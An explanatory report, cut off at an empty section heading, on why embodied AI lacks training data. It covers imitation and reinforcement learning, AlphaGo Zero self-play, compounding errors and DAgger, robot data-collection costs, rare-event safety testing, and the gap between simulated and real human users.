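# The shortage of real-world interaction data for training embodied AI

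## Where have AI systems got their training data until now?

Embodied AI perceives and acts in the physical world through a body or vehicle, such as a robot arm, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. Like other modern AI, it learns from examples, but few recorded examples of physical action exist. Language models, which power chatbots, learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, and programs that play chess or Go learned by playing against themselves. Embodied AI has no comparable supply of either kind of data, and researchers disagree about how much this will slow robotics, or AI as a whole.

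### What a robot learns from

A robot arm loading a dishwasher must, many times a second, turn the current camera image and the angles of its joints into its next movement. The trained model that does this is called the *policy*. A policy $\pi_\theta$ takes an observation $o_t$ at time $t$ and returns an action $a_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training sets.

A *trajectory* is the time-ordered record of everything the arm sensed and did during one attempt, from reaching for the first plate to letting go of the last fork. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produced for a policy to imitate. One common way to make demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and motions.

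*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the basic step. The policy receives the robot's state and the camera view at one moment of a recorded demonstration and predicts the next action, for instance as a set of joint angles. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the difference between the prediction and what the arm did.

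In *reinforcement learning*, the arm learns from scores instead of demonstrations. It tries to load the dishwasher and receives a score for the outcome (say, one point for each unbroken plate in the rack). Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This method needs a great many attempts and a reliable score for each.

Developers want to avoid training a policy from scratch for every kitchen. A *robot foundation model* is a policy pretrained on broad data, from many tasks and often many robots, and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. A model that has already handled cups, drawers and cutlery should need fewer demonstrations with a particular arm and rack. The same approach worked for language models, but they had far more pretraining data.

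### Text that already existed

The basic training exercise for a language model is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If each word in "Rinse the plates before you stack them" is one token, the model must predict "the" from "Rinse", then "plates" from "Rinse the", and so on to the end. The seven words give six exercises, and the sentence itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so one full window of text supplied about two thousand exercises. This is why Our World in Data (2026) counts each token as one data point for models of this type.

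Formally, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the token $x_t$ that really came next. Imitation learning can use nearly the same formula, with the recorded action in place of the next token and the robot's observations in place of the preceding words. The mathematics carries over easily. The trouble is that billions of people had already typed out the words, while hardly anyone had recorded the joint angles.

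Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens, and added about 90 billion tokens from another collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Because this was more text than the training run would use, they could favour the sources they thought best. The run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

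Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, because the estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities. The calculation in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) starts with the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, and assumes 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. This gives a little over 400 trillion tokens, while a simulation that varies each factor over its plausible range gives a median of 510 trillion. The paper then adjusts the total down, because only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and up by a factor of as much as five, because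 a model can benefit from reading the same text several times.

Estimates of how fast training sets grow differ. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and got a factor of 2.4 a year. An undated Epoch AI page on dataset sizes gives 3.7 a year, or a doubling roughly every six months. The rate calculated from the page's own table depends on which models are compared. The table lists about 370 billion data points for GPT-3 in May 2020 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, a hundredfold rise in just under five years, or about 2.5 a year. By far the largest entry is 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025, compared with 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. Ending the trend at gpt-oss-120b gives a little over 3 a year. At either rate, developers are using up text much faster than people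 write it.

Villalobos and colleagues projected that training sets would reach the size of the whole usable stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for the computing power used. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The later paper counts much more of the web as usable, citing experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered web pages outperformed those trained on hand-picked collections. It also predicts that developers will get past the limit by using generated data and methods that learn more from each token.

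The same paper estimates in a footnote that hiring ten million people to type new text at 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The paper describes this as uneconomical for general training. In robotics, however, paying people to produce examples is normal. Understanding AI, a newsletter that interviewed dozens of founders, engineers and researchers, found companies hiring people to steer robots, or to do household chores with cameras on their caps, because no internet-sized record of everyday physical tasks exists.

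### Games that a program plays against itself

Go players had also left a ready-made corpus. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the first version of AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned from databases of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero did not use them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, justifies dropping the human games on the grounds that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even good data may limit how well a system that copies it can perform.

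AlphaGo Zero learned by *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system generates its training data by playing against copies of itself.

1. A neural network, with random parameters at the start, takes a board position $s$. It returns a probability for each possible move, written $p$, and a forecast $v$ of whether the player to move will win.
2. Before each move the program looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that follows promising lines of play and averages the network's forecasts for the positions at the end of them. It runs 1,600 such simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The result is a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which favours the moves that the search visited most.
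3. The program draws a move from $\pi$, and does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules then give the winner, $z$, as $+1$ or $-1$.
4. For every position in the game, the program stores $s$, $\pi$ and $z$.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities $p$ come closer to $\pi$ and its forecast $v$ comes closer to $z$.
6. The improved network guides the search in later games. DeepMind let a new version take over only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far; the winner then generated games in batches of 25,000.

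The quantity that step 5 minimises is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The middle term is the same type of penalty as in next-token prediction, with the search's preferred moves as the right answers. The last term keeps the parameters small so that the network does not merely memorise its games. (Here $\pi$ is the search's output, not the robot policy $\pi_\theta$ above.) Progress depends on the search, because a network that can look ahead usually picks stronger moves than the same network answering at once. This gives the network a somewhat better player to imitate, and producing that player's moves requires only computing time.

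After about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Self-play produced better training data here than the human games did.

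Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and again Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero used 800 simulations a move and updated a single network continually, without the test matches of step 6. The game counts and training times below are DeepMind's own, and the last column divides one by the other.

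| Run | Games generated | Training time | Games per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | about 3 days | about 19 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | about 40 days | about 8 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | about 1,360 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | about 560 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | about 170 |

Developers can generate more of this kind of data by buying more chips, because many games can run in parallel. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move Go game takes 80 seconds, so DeepMind must have run well over a thousand games at once to finish 19 a second. For AlphaZero, it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and only 64, of a later type, to train the network.

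Two conditions let AlphaGo Zero generate its own training data by playing against itself, and DeepMind lists both among the things a programmer would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The first is a simulation of the rules that could compute exactly which position would follow from any move, thousands of times a second. The second is an automatic score. The usual human scoring of Go is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which avoids the problem.

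Go is also convenient because one player wins even when both move at random, so the first game already contains something to learn from. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see the whole board.

### Practice on code, mathematics and computer use

Reinforcement learning also works for programming, because programming meets both conditions. It is not self-play in the strict sense, since there is no opponent. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates. The model writes a hundred candidate functions, a computer runs each of them against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to the successful ones. The simulation is exact because the code runs in training just as it would in use, and the tests supply the score.

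Software can also check mathematics, either by comparing a final answer with a known one or by going through a formal proof line by line. For computer tasks such as filling in forms, moving files or booking a ticket, developers can let the model click and type in a copy of a website or a desktop inside a virtual machine, then use a script to check the result, such as whether the booking exists. They can reset the copy in moments and run thousands of copies at once. As with Go, the amount of practice depends mainly on how much computing power a developer will pay for.

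For AI-generated training data, being able to check its quality matters more than having a lot of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. But models trained repeatedly on unchecked output can drift towards uniform and unrealistic text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues find generated data most promising where outputs are easy to verify, such as in mathematics, programming and games. One of their examples is AlphaGeometry, which was trained purely on synthetic data from attempts at geometry problems. They were unsure whether this success would carry over to ordinary language, where no program can simply look up whether an answer is good.

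Digital tasks meet the conditions to different degrees. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a copied website may leave out some of the real site's difficult behaviour. Developers can fix both problems in software, by writing better tests and more accurate copies.

### What the dishwasher lacks

No exact simulation exists for handling physical objects. When a gripper closes on the rim of a wet plate, the plate's next position depends on friction, the film of water, how the fingers bend and what the plate is leaning against. Physics simulators approximate these effects, and robot companies do train robots to walk in them, but handling objects has proved harder. AlphaGo Zero could examine 1,600 continuations before each move because every one followed the true rules of Go. A robot arm that planned the same way would rely on approximations, and its errors would add up with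 every contact.

Household chores also lack an automatic score. A person can see at a glance that a dishwasher is properly loaded, but a program would have to determine from camera images that the plates face the spray, the glasses do not knock together, nothing has cracked, and the lower spray arm can still turn. Each check is a separate perception problem, and few of them carry over to other chores, such as folding a towel.

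Even with a simulator and a way to score attempts, a robot arm that starts with random movements may never put a plate in the rack, which leaves no success to reinforce. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot did not learn the task when they rewarded only the finished job. They then added partial rewards, such as points for touching the hammer, lifting it and bringing it to the nail. People have to design such rewards by hand, mostly from scratch for each task. With these rewards, the robot learned in 50 hours of training, but it used an awkward grip that would probably fail on a real hammer, in part because the simulator handled friction imperfectly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and swung the hammer better. However, a person had to perform each demonstration, and all 25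 covered the same task with the same tool.

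## Why must physical experience be collected in real time?

A demonstration of loading a dishwasher takes as long to record as the loading itself, so five minutes of work by a person and a robot yield one example. Extra robots can record more examples at the same time. But a policy also has to learn from the situations that its own mistakes create, and nobody can record those until the policy has made the mistakes.

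### What a trajectory records

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that Google trained on human demonstrations of kitchen tasks. Each demonstration has an instruction, such as "place water bottle upright", and a series of camera images, each paired with a command to the robot. A command consists of 11 numbers: seven control the gripper's position, angle and opening, three move the robot's base, and one switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The policy issues three commands a second, so ten seconds at this rate comes to 30 images and 330 numbers.

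Other robots also record the angles of their joints, and some measure force or touch. Most of these signals are missing from ordinary video.

| Signal | Example | In ordinary video? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | The view from the robot's camera at each step | Yes, though often from a bystander's position |
| State of the body | Joint angles, or the height of the gripper | Only as far as the picture shows it |
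| Motor commands | RT-1's 11 numbers per step | No |
| Force and touch | How hard the fingers press on a glass | No |
| Outcome | 1 if the robot lifted the object, 0 if it did not | Sometimes visible, rarely labelled |

The signals must also be synchronized, as the trade site Tech Times points out. If images and commands were half a second out of step, the policy would learn to close its gripper too early or too late when picking up a cup.

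Recording a signal separately can help even when it is already visible in the camera image. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to pick objects out of a bin. With camera images alone, the arm succeeded in 53% of attempts. Success rose to 58% when the policy was also told whether the gripper was open, and to 70% when it was given the gripper's height as well. All three versions learned from the same 580,000 recorded grasps.

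Touch is often missing from robot data too. Potter notes that people who steer a robot often cannot feel what it is holding, so their recordings may be poor examples of delicate handling.

### Why recordings of experts are not enough

A policy trained on hundreds of flawless demonstrations of loading plates may still move its gripper a centimetre too far to the left. The demonstrators rarely missed by that much, so the policy has few examples of what to do next, and its next movement is likely to be worse. If the plate then tilts, the camera shows a scene unlike any in the training data. RT-1's training episodes all ended in success, so they could show a recovery only where a demonstrator slipped and then corrected the mistake.

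A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A policy's action changes what the policy sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. The task has $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (ruined). If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

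$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square arises because the policy has $T$ chances to leave the expert's path, so it departs about $T\epsilon$ times, and each departure can spoil up to $T$ steps. The limit is tight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length.

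Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and issues three commands a second. The table below gives the expected number of ruined steps in two cases. In the first, each mistake ruins five steps before the robot recovers. In the second, the first mistake ruins that step and all later ones, so the expected number over $T$ steps is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]$.

| Steps | Duration | Robot recovers in five steps | Robot never recovers | Upper limit, $T^2\epsilon$ |
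|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 seconds | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 33 seconds | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 300 | 100 seconds | 1.5 | 41 | 90 |

When the task is ten times as long, the robot that can recover loses ten times as many steps, while the one that cannot loses almost ninety times as many.

This calculation treats each action as either right or wrong, like a move in a board game. A robot arm moves continuously, so it is always slightly off, and small errors can compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that compounding errors appear milder when actions are discrete, and that changing the training loss may be enough to remove the harmful effect of task length. For continuous movement, the paper cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from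 growing exponentially in the worst case. It therefore studies changes to what the policy predicts and to how people collect the data.

One such change is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error over $H$ steps grows as $2^H$ if the policy predicts one action at a time, and as $(k+1)^{H/k}$ if it predicts $k$. Over 30 steps, the first expression is about a billion, and the second, with chunks of ten actions, is 1,331. Deciding less often does not seem to explain the benefit, because policies that decided at every step, but from an older observation, did about as well. In many real tasks, errors do less harm than in these worst cases. A dishwasher rack, for example, has slots that guide a slightly misplaced plate into position.

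### Corrections on the policy's own states

Ross and Bagnell's limit applies when an expert makes recordings once and then leaves. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, the expert stays and supplies the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, while a computer records every state it gets into, including those that follow from its mistakes.
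3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action that they would have taken.
4. The developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that performs best in a test.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps. This keeps the first clumsy policies from filling the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

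With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Setting $u=5$ gives the figures in the table for the robot that recovers. But if the robot drops a glass, an expert cannot undo the damage, so $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

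DAgger requires more of the expert's time, spread over many rounds. The number of rounds needed for its performance guarantee grows nearly in proportion to the length of the task, or faster if mistakes have serious consequences. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario Bros., a planning program could supply the expert's corrections automatically. For a robot in a kitchen, a person usually has to work out what the arm should have done.

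The data in step 2 is *on-policy data*, which the current version of the policy produces by acting. Such data also matters in reinforcement learning. Kalashnikov and colleagues first trained their arm on 580,000 grasps from earlier experiments, after which it picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. They then let the policy make about 28,000 more grasps while it continued to train, and success rose to 96%. Failures fell by over two-thirds with less than 5% more data, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. The researchers suggest that the policy had overestimated how well some untried movements would work, and that trying them corrected the error quickly.

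### The first large collections

Teams at Google made three of the largest early collections of robot experience, and the figures below come from those teams. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues had robot arms grasp household and office objects from bins. Kalashnikov and colleagues did the same in 2018 with a more capable policy. For RT-1, people demonstrated how to carry out more than 700 instructions, mostly in rooms Google had set up to resemble parts of its office kitchens.

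| Collection | Who acted | Robots | Period | Attempts | Attempts per robot per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Robots alone | 6 to 14 | 2 months | about 800,000 | 29,000 to 67,000 |
| QT-Opt | Robots alone | 7 | 4 months | 580,000 | about 21,000 |
| RT-1 | Robots with human demonstrators | 13 | 17 months | about 130,000 | about 590 |

The last column shows attempts per robot per month. The robots that worked alone made at least 35 times as many as those that needed a demonstrator, but practised only one skill.

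In QT-Opt, the robots spent only a small part of the four months acting. The 580,000 grasps took about 800 robot-hours, or five seconds each, out of the roughly 20,000 hours that seven robots have available in that time. The data came from several separate experiments, so the team was doing other work for some of the remaining hours. Recording RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations cannot have filled 17 months either. People needed only 2 to 4 seconds to carry out the kind of instruction involved. Even if the average demonstration took 30 seconds, 13 robots working without a break could have recorded them all in three and a half days.

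Much of the remaining time is spent on work before and after each attempt. After each one, a person or machine has to reset the scene. Grasping from a bin is unusually convenient because the robot can do this itself by dropping the object back in. Levine and colleagues gave their metal bins sloped sides so that objects would not get stuck in the corners. Their robots could also score their own grasps by checking whether the fingers had closed completely and by comparing photographs of the bin from before and after the drop. People only had to replace the objects and switch the system on.

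Even this simple set-up produced less variety when nobody was there, because Kalashnikov and colleagues changed the objects every four hours during business hours but left the robots to practise on the same ones at night and on weekends. Resetting a dishwasher takes far more work. Someone has to unload it, put the dishes back on the counter and perhaps make them dirty again, which can take longer than the robot's attempt to load it.

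Hardware also wears out. The fingers of Levine and colleagues' grippers wore down unevenly over the months of collection, until no two robots were quite alike. The team welcomed this as extra variety in the training data. But for a policy that must place a plate within a few millimetres, changes in the fingers can make old recordings less accurate.

Safety limits how freely a robot can experiment. Levine and colleagues' arms started with random movements, which picked something up in 10% to 30% of attempts, and towards the end they still made one decision in ten at random. This does little harm when a light arm is reaching into a metal bin, but it would be dangerous near a pan of boiling water, where the robot would need a supervisor, a restricted range of movements or a better starting policy. Kalashnikov and colleagues started with a simple scripted policy instead of fully random movements.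 It succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts, and the learned policy replaced it after reaching a 50% success rate. Robots under human control can still have accidents, and Potter describes some in which operators forget that they are steering a robot and suddenly move in a way that it cannot handle.

### What more robots can and cannot speed up

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long a fleet of robots would take to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. It assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second, so one robot working day and night would need more than 6,000 years. Allowing for idle time and repetitive data, the post raises this to 70,000 robot-years, which means 70 years for a thousand robots or one year for 70,000. It then shortens the time by adding simulation and human video. The author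 calls the numbers "made-up math". They also depend on the robots encountering new tasks and places, since an arm that repeats one factory task all year adds little new data.

A larger fleet shortens only part of each training round. Suppose a round needs $N$ attempts of duration $d$, shared among $M$ robots. The result of an attempt becomes known after a delay $f$, and retraining takes a time $g$. Then $R$ rounds, one after another, take about

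$$R\left(\frac{N}{M}\,d + f + g\right).$$

Adding robots can reduce the first term to $d$, the duration of a single attempt, but has no effect on $f$ or $g$. For the dishwasher, suppose training takes 20 rounds of 1,000 attempts, and loading the machine takes ten minutes per attempt. Each round also includes a two-hour wait for the wash to show whether the plates come out clean, and a day for retraining. One robot would need about 160 days, a hundred robots about 23 days, and a thousand robots about 22 days, so the last 900 robots would save about one day.

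Some results take much longer. If it takes two weeks to find out whether a plant repotted by a robot has survived, 20 successive rounds will take at least 40 weeks, however many robots are used. Developers can instead use an earlier sign of success, such as a photograph of a loaded dishwasher, but they risk rewarding work that only looks right.

Researchers can also let collection and training overlap. Kalashnikov and colleagues considered it impractical to collect grasps on a wide range of objects again after every change to the policy, so they chose a learning method that could reuse old grasps. In the final stage, the robots collected new grasps while the policy trained. This reduces waiting, but much of the data then comes from earlier versions of the policy, which make different mistakes from the current one.

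AlphaGo Zero could run frequent rounds of data collection because it played 19 games a second, producing a batch of 25,000 in about 22 minutes. Levine and colleagues' robots needed almost two days for 25,000 grasps, even though each grasp lasted only a few seconds and involved far fewer decisions than a game of Go. The team updated its network four times in two months, and about half of the data came from random grasps.

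### Rare events

A robot may also have to work for a long time before it meets the event that matters. Suppose a developer wants to show that a robot breaks no more than one plate in 10,000. If $R$ is the probability that the robot handles a plate safely, the probability of handling $n$ plates without a breakage is $R^n$. To reach a confidence level $C$ without a single failure, the test must include

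$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

plates. For 95% confidence this comes to about 30,000. At ten seconds a plate, one robot could finish in three and a half days.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

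A real fleet will eventually have a fatal accident, and then it needs far more miles to demonstrate its safety. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. If the cars were 20% safer than people, proving it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Less serious events are common enough to measure much sooner. If no reported injuries occurred, the same fleet could drive far enough in two months to show that it matches the human injury rate. For reported crashes, it would need one month, again if none occurred.

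A larger fleet reduces these times because cars can drive in parallel. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks. But the results apply to the software that drove those miles, and developers keep changing it. Kalra and Paddock warn that checking each improvement would take many millions more miles.

Their calculation is for proving safety, and training a driving policy may take a very different number of miles. But rare events also provide few training examples. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. At the human rate, a fleet would have about one death every 92 million miles, so it can learn about the worst accidents only from near misses, simulations or other people's records.

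Crash rates have since become measurable for at least one company. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. The comparison required laborious adjustment because companies must report crashes under different rules from ordinary drivers. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles.

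## Why does learning to deal with people require live people?

A plate responds to a push the same way regardless of how the robot handled it yesterday. A person taking a cup from a robot arm responds to how fast the arm is moving, what they expect it to do next, and perhaps whether it spilled coffee on them last week. A recording shows how one person reacted to one movement of the arm, but not how they would have reacted if it had moved differently.

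### What a log of handovers leaves out

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 handovers in which a robot brings a cup forward over two seconds, stops 40 centimetres from the person and opens its gripper when it senses a pull. The developers now want the robot to bring the cup forward in one second. Some people will take the cup sooner, others will lean back, and a few may grab at it while it is still moving. The developers can't tell from the log how common each reaction will be, because it contains no one-second approaches.

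Let $h_t$ be everything the robot and the person have done up to time $t$, $a_t$ the robot's next movement, and $y_t$ the person's response. To choose its movements well, the robot needs an estimate of

$$P(y_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

for every movement it might make. The log supplies this only for movements the old policy made. One different movement also changes the history $h_{t+1}$, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. If the new policy hesitates halfway, the recorded person still reaches for a cup that has not arrived.

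Even a more varied log can still mislead a policy about how a robot's behavior affects people. If the robot that collected the data slowed down whenever someone looked nervous, slow approaches and nervous reactions will occur together in the log, and a policy trained on it may learn to avoid slow approaches. To find out how speed affects people, developers have to vary it at random in a live experiment and observe the reactions.

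The same problem arises when a car merges into traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a driving policy trained among cars replayed from recordings. If the policy merges a second earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind does not brake, although a real driver would. The method uses replayed cars anyway because it scores the policy against the recorded driver's route, which would no longer be a valid comparison if the other cars reacted.

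### When recorded people are enough

A robot can learn to keep out of people's way from recordings of them. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, converted 33.8 hours of video from city walks into maps of walkable ground and the paths of pedestrians. A simulated robot then learned to cross these scenes by reinforcement learning. The pedestrians kept to their recorded paths even if the robot stood in front of them. The policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a physical robot with no further training. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, but the team also trained versions among simulated pedestrians that reacted to the robot, and those versions did worse overall.

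Pedestrians who ignore the robot are in one respect a harder test, because the robot has to do all the avoiding. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) deliberately uses simulated pedestrians of this kind in training, so the policy cannot learn to rely on people stepping aside. But such training gives no practice in negotiation. A robot that always gives way may wait a long time at a busy doorway. To learn when a small movement forward will make someone stop, it has to train with people who respond.

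Simulated reactions bring a different problem, because the results depend on how the reactions are generated. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested driving programs in two kinds of simulated traffic. In the first, the surrounding cars follow a fixed rule for keeping their distance from the car ahead. In the second, a learned model controls the cars most relevant to the program being tested. The scores below, out of 100, combine safety, comfort and progress in difficult scenarios.

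| Driver | Fixed-rule traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid, mostly rule-based | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver's route | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two programs' ranking reverses between the two kinds of simulated traffic. The human's route had worked in real traffic, so its low score among the fixed-rule cars suggests that those cars react unrealistically. However, the researchers did not check either ranking on real roads.

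### People adapt, and nobody can reset them

Once people learn that the robot always lets go when they pull, they will probably start pulling earlier. The log of 10,000 handovers is then out of date, because it was recorded when people were still cautious beginners. If the developers adjust the grip to suit the new habit, people may adjust again.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a small example of this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Over repeated games with an AI partner, people made a growing share of the deliveries, although the pair's overall performance did not noticeably change. Anyone relying on a log of the first few games would have underestimated people's later share. This was a browser game with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about how people adapt to a machine that could hurt them.

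Self-play does not solve the problem either. In Go, a program that beats strong copies of itself will usually beat people too, because an opponent's unexpected move is normally a worse one, but in a shared task a partner's unexpected move may be sensible. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes game-playing agents, some of them trained by self-play, that stopped making progress when a human partner did something as ordinary as leaving plates on several counters. They stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could do every step of the recipe.

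A person startled by a fast-moving robot arm cannot be reset to how they were before they met it, the way a Go board can be cleared or an object dropped back into its bin. Researchers can vary the order in which participants meet different versions, which balances out the effects of experience but does not remove them. When the first reaction is what matters, each attempt needs a new person. Twenty rounds of 1,000 attempts, the schedule assumed earlier for the dishwasher, would need 20,000 people.

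### Simulated users in conversation

Developers of customer-service agents often have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test. They compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators in the customer's role, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

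The simulated customers were easier to serve than the human participants. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while a person might mention only a return and the name Sarah. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers prompted one simulator to behave more like the participants, its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. The participants were acting out written roles, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulators even more.

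Live people also provide judgments that the automatic score doesn't capture. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, participants considered 71% successful, and they considered a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. Some of this gap arises because these tasks were selected for their failures, and a sixth simulated run might have succeeded. Selection explains less well why the agent succeeded with only 39% of participants on tasks where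 its success rate in simulation was 60%.

The simulation also hid a difference between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Simulated users lack some human behaviour. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the user in tests such as τ-bench cannot decline the goal, so the test cannot measure whether anyone would want the service. A care robot that learned from such users would never practise with someone who decides halfway through that they do not want help. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found that simulated users spoke far more often than people, who carried out their tasks mostly in silence. In a kitchen, a robot would have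 to infer from a person's movements what a simulated user would have said aloud.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick, repeatable comparisons of many agents. They suggest that developers then have people test the agents on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. A success rate measured only with simulators is a poor estimate of how an agent will do with customers.

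### Simulated people and physical robots

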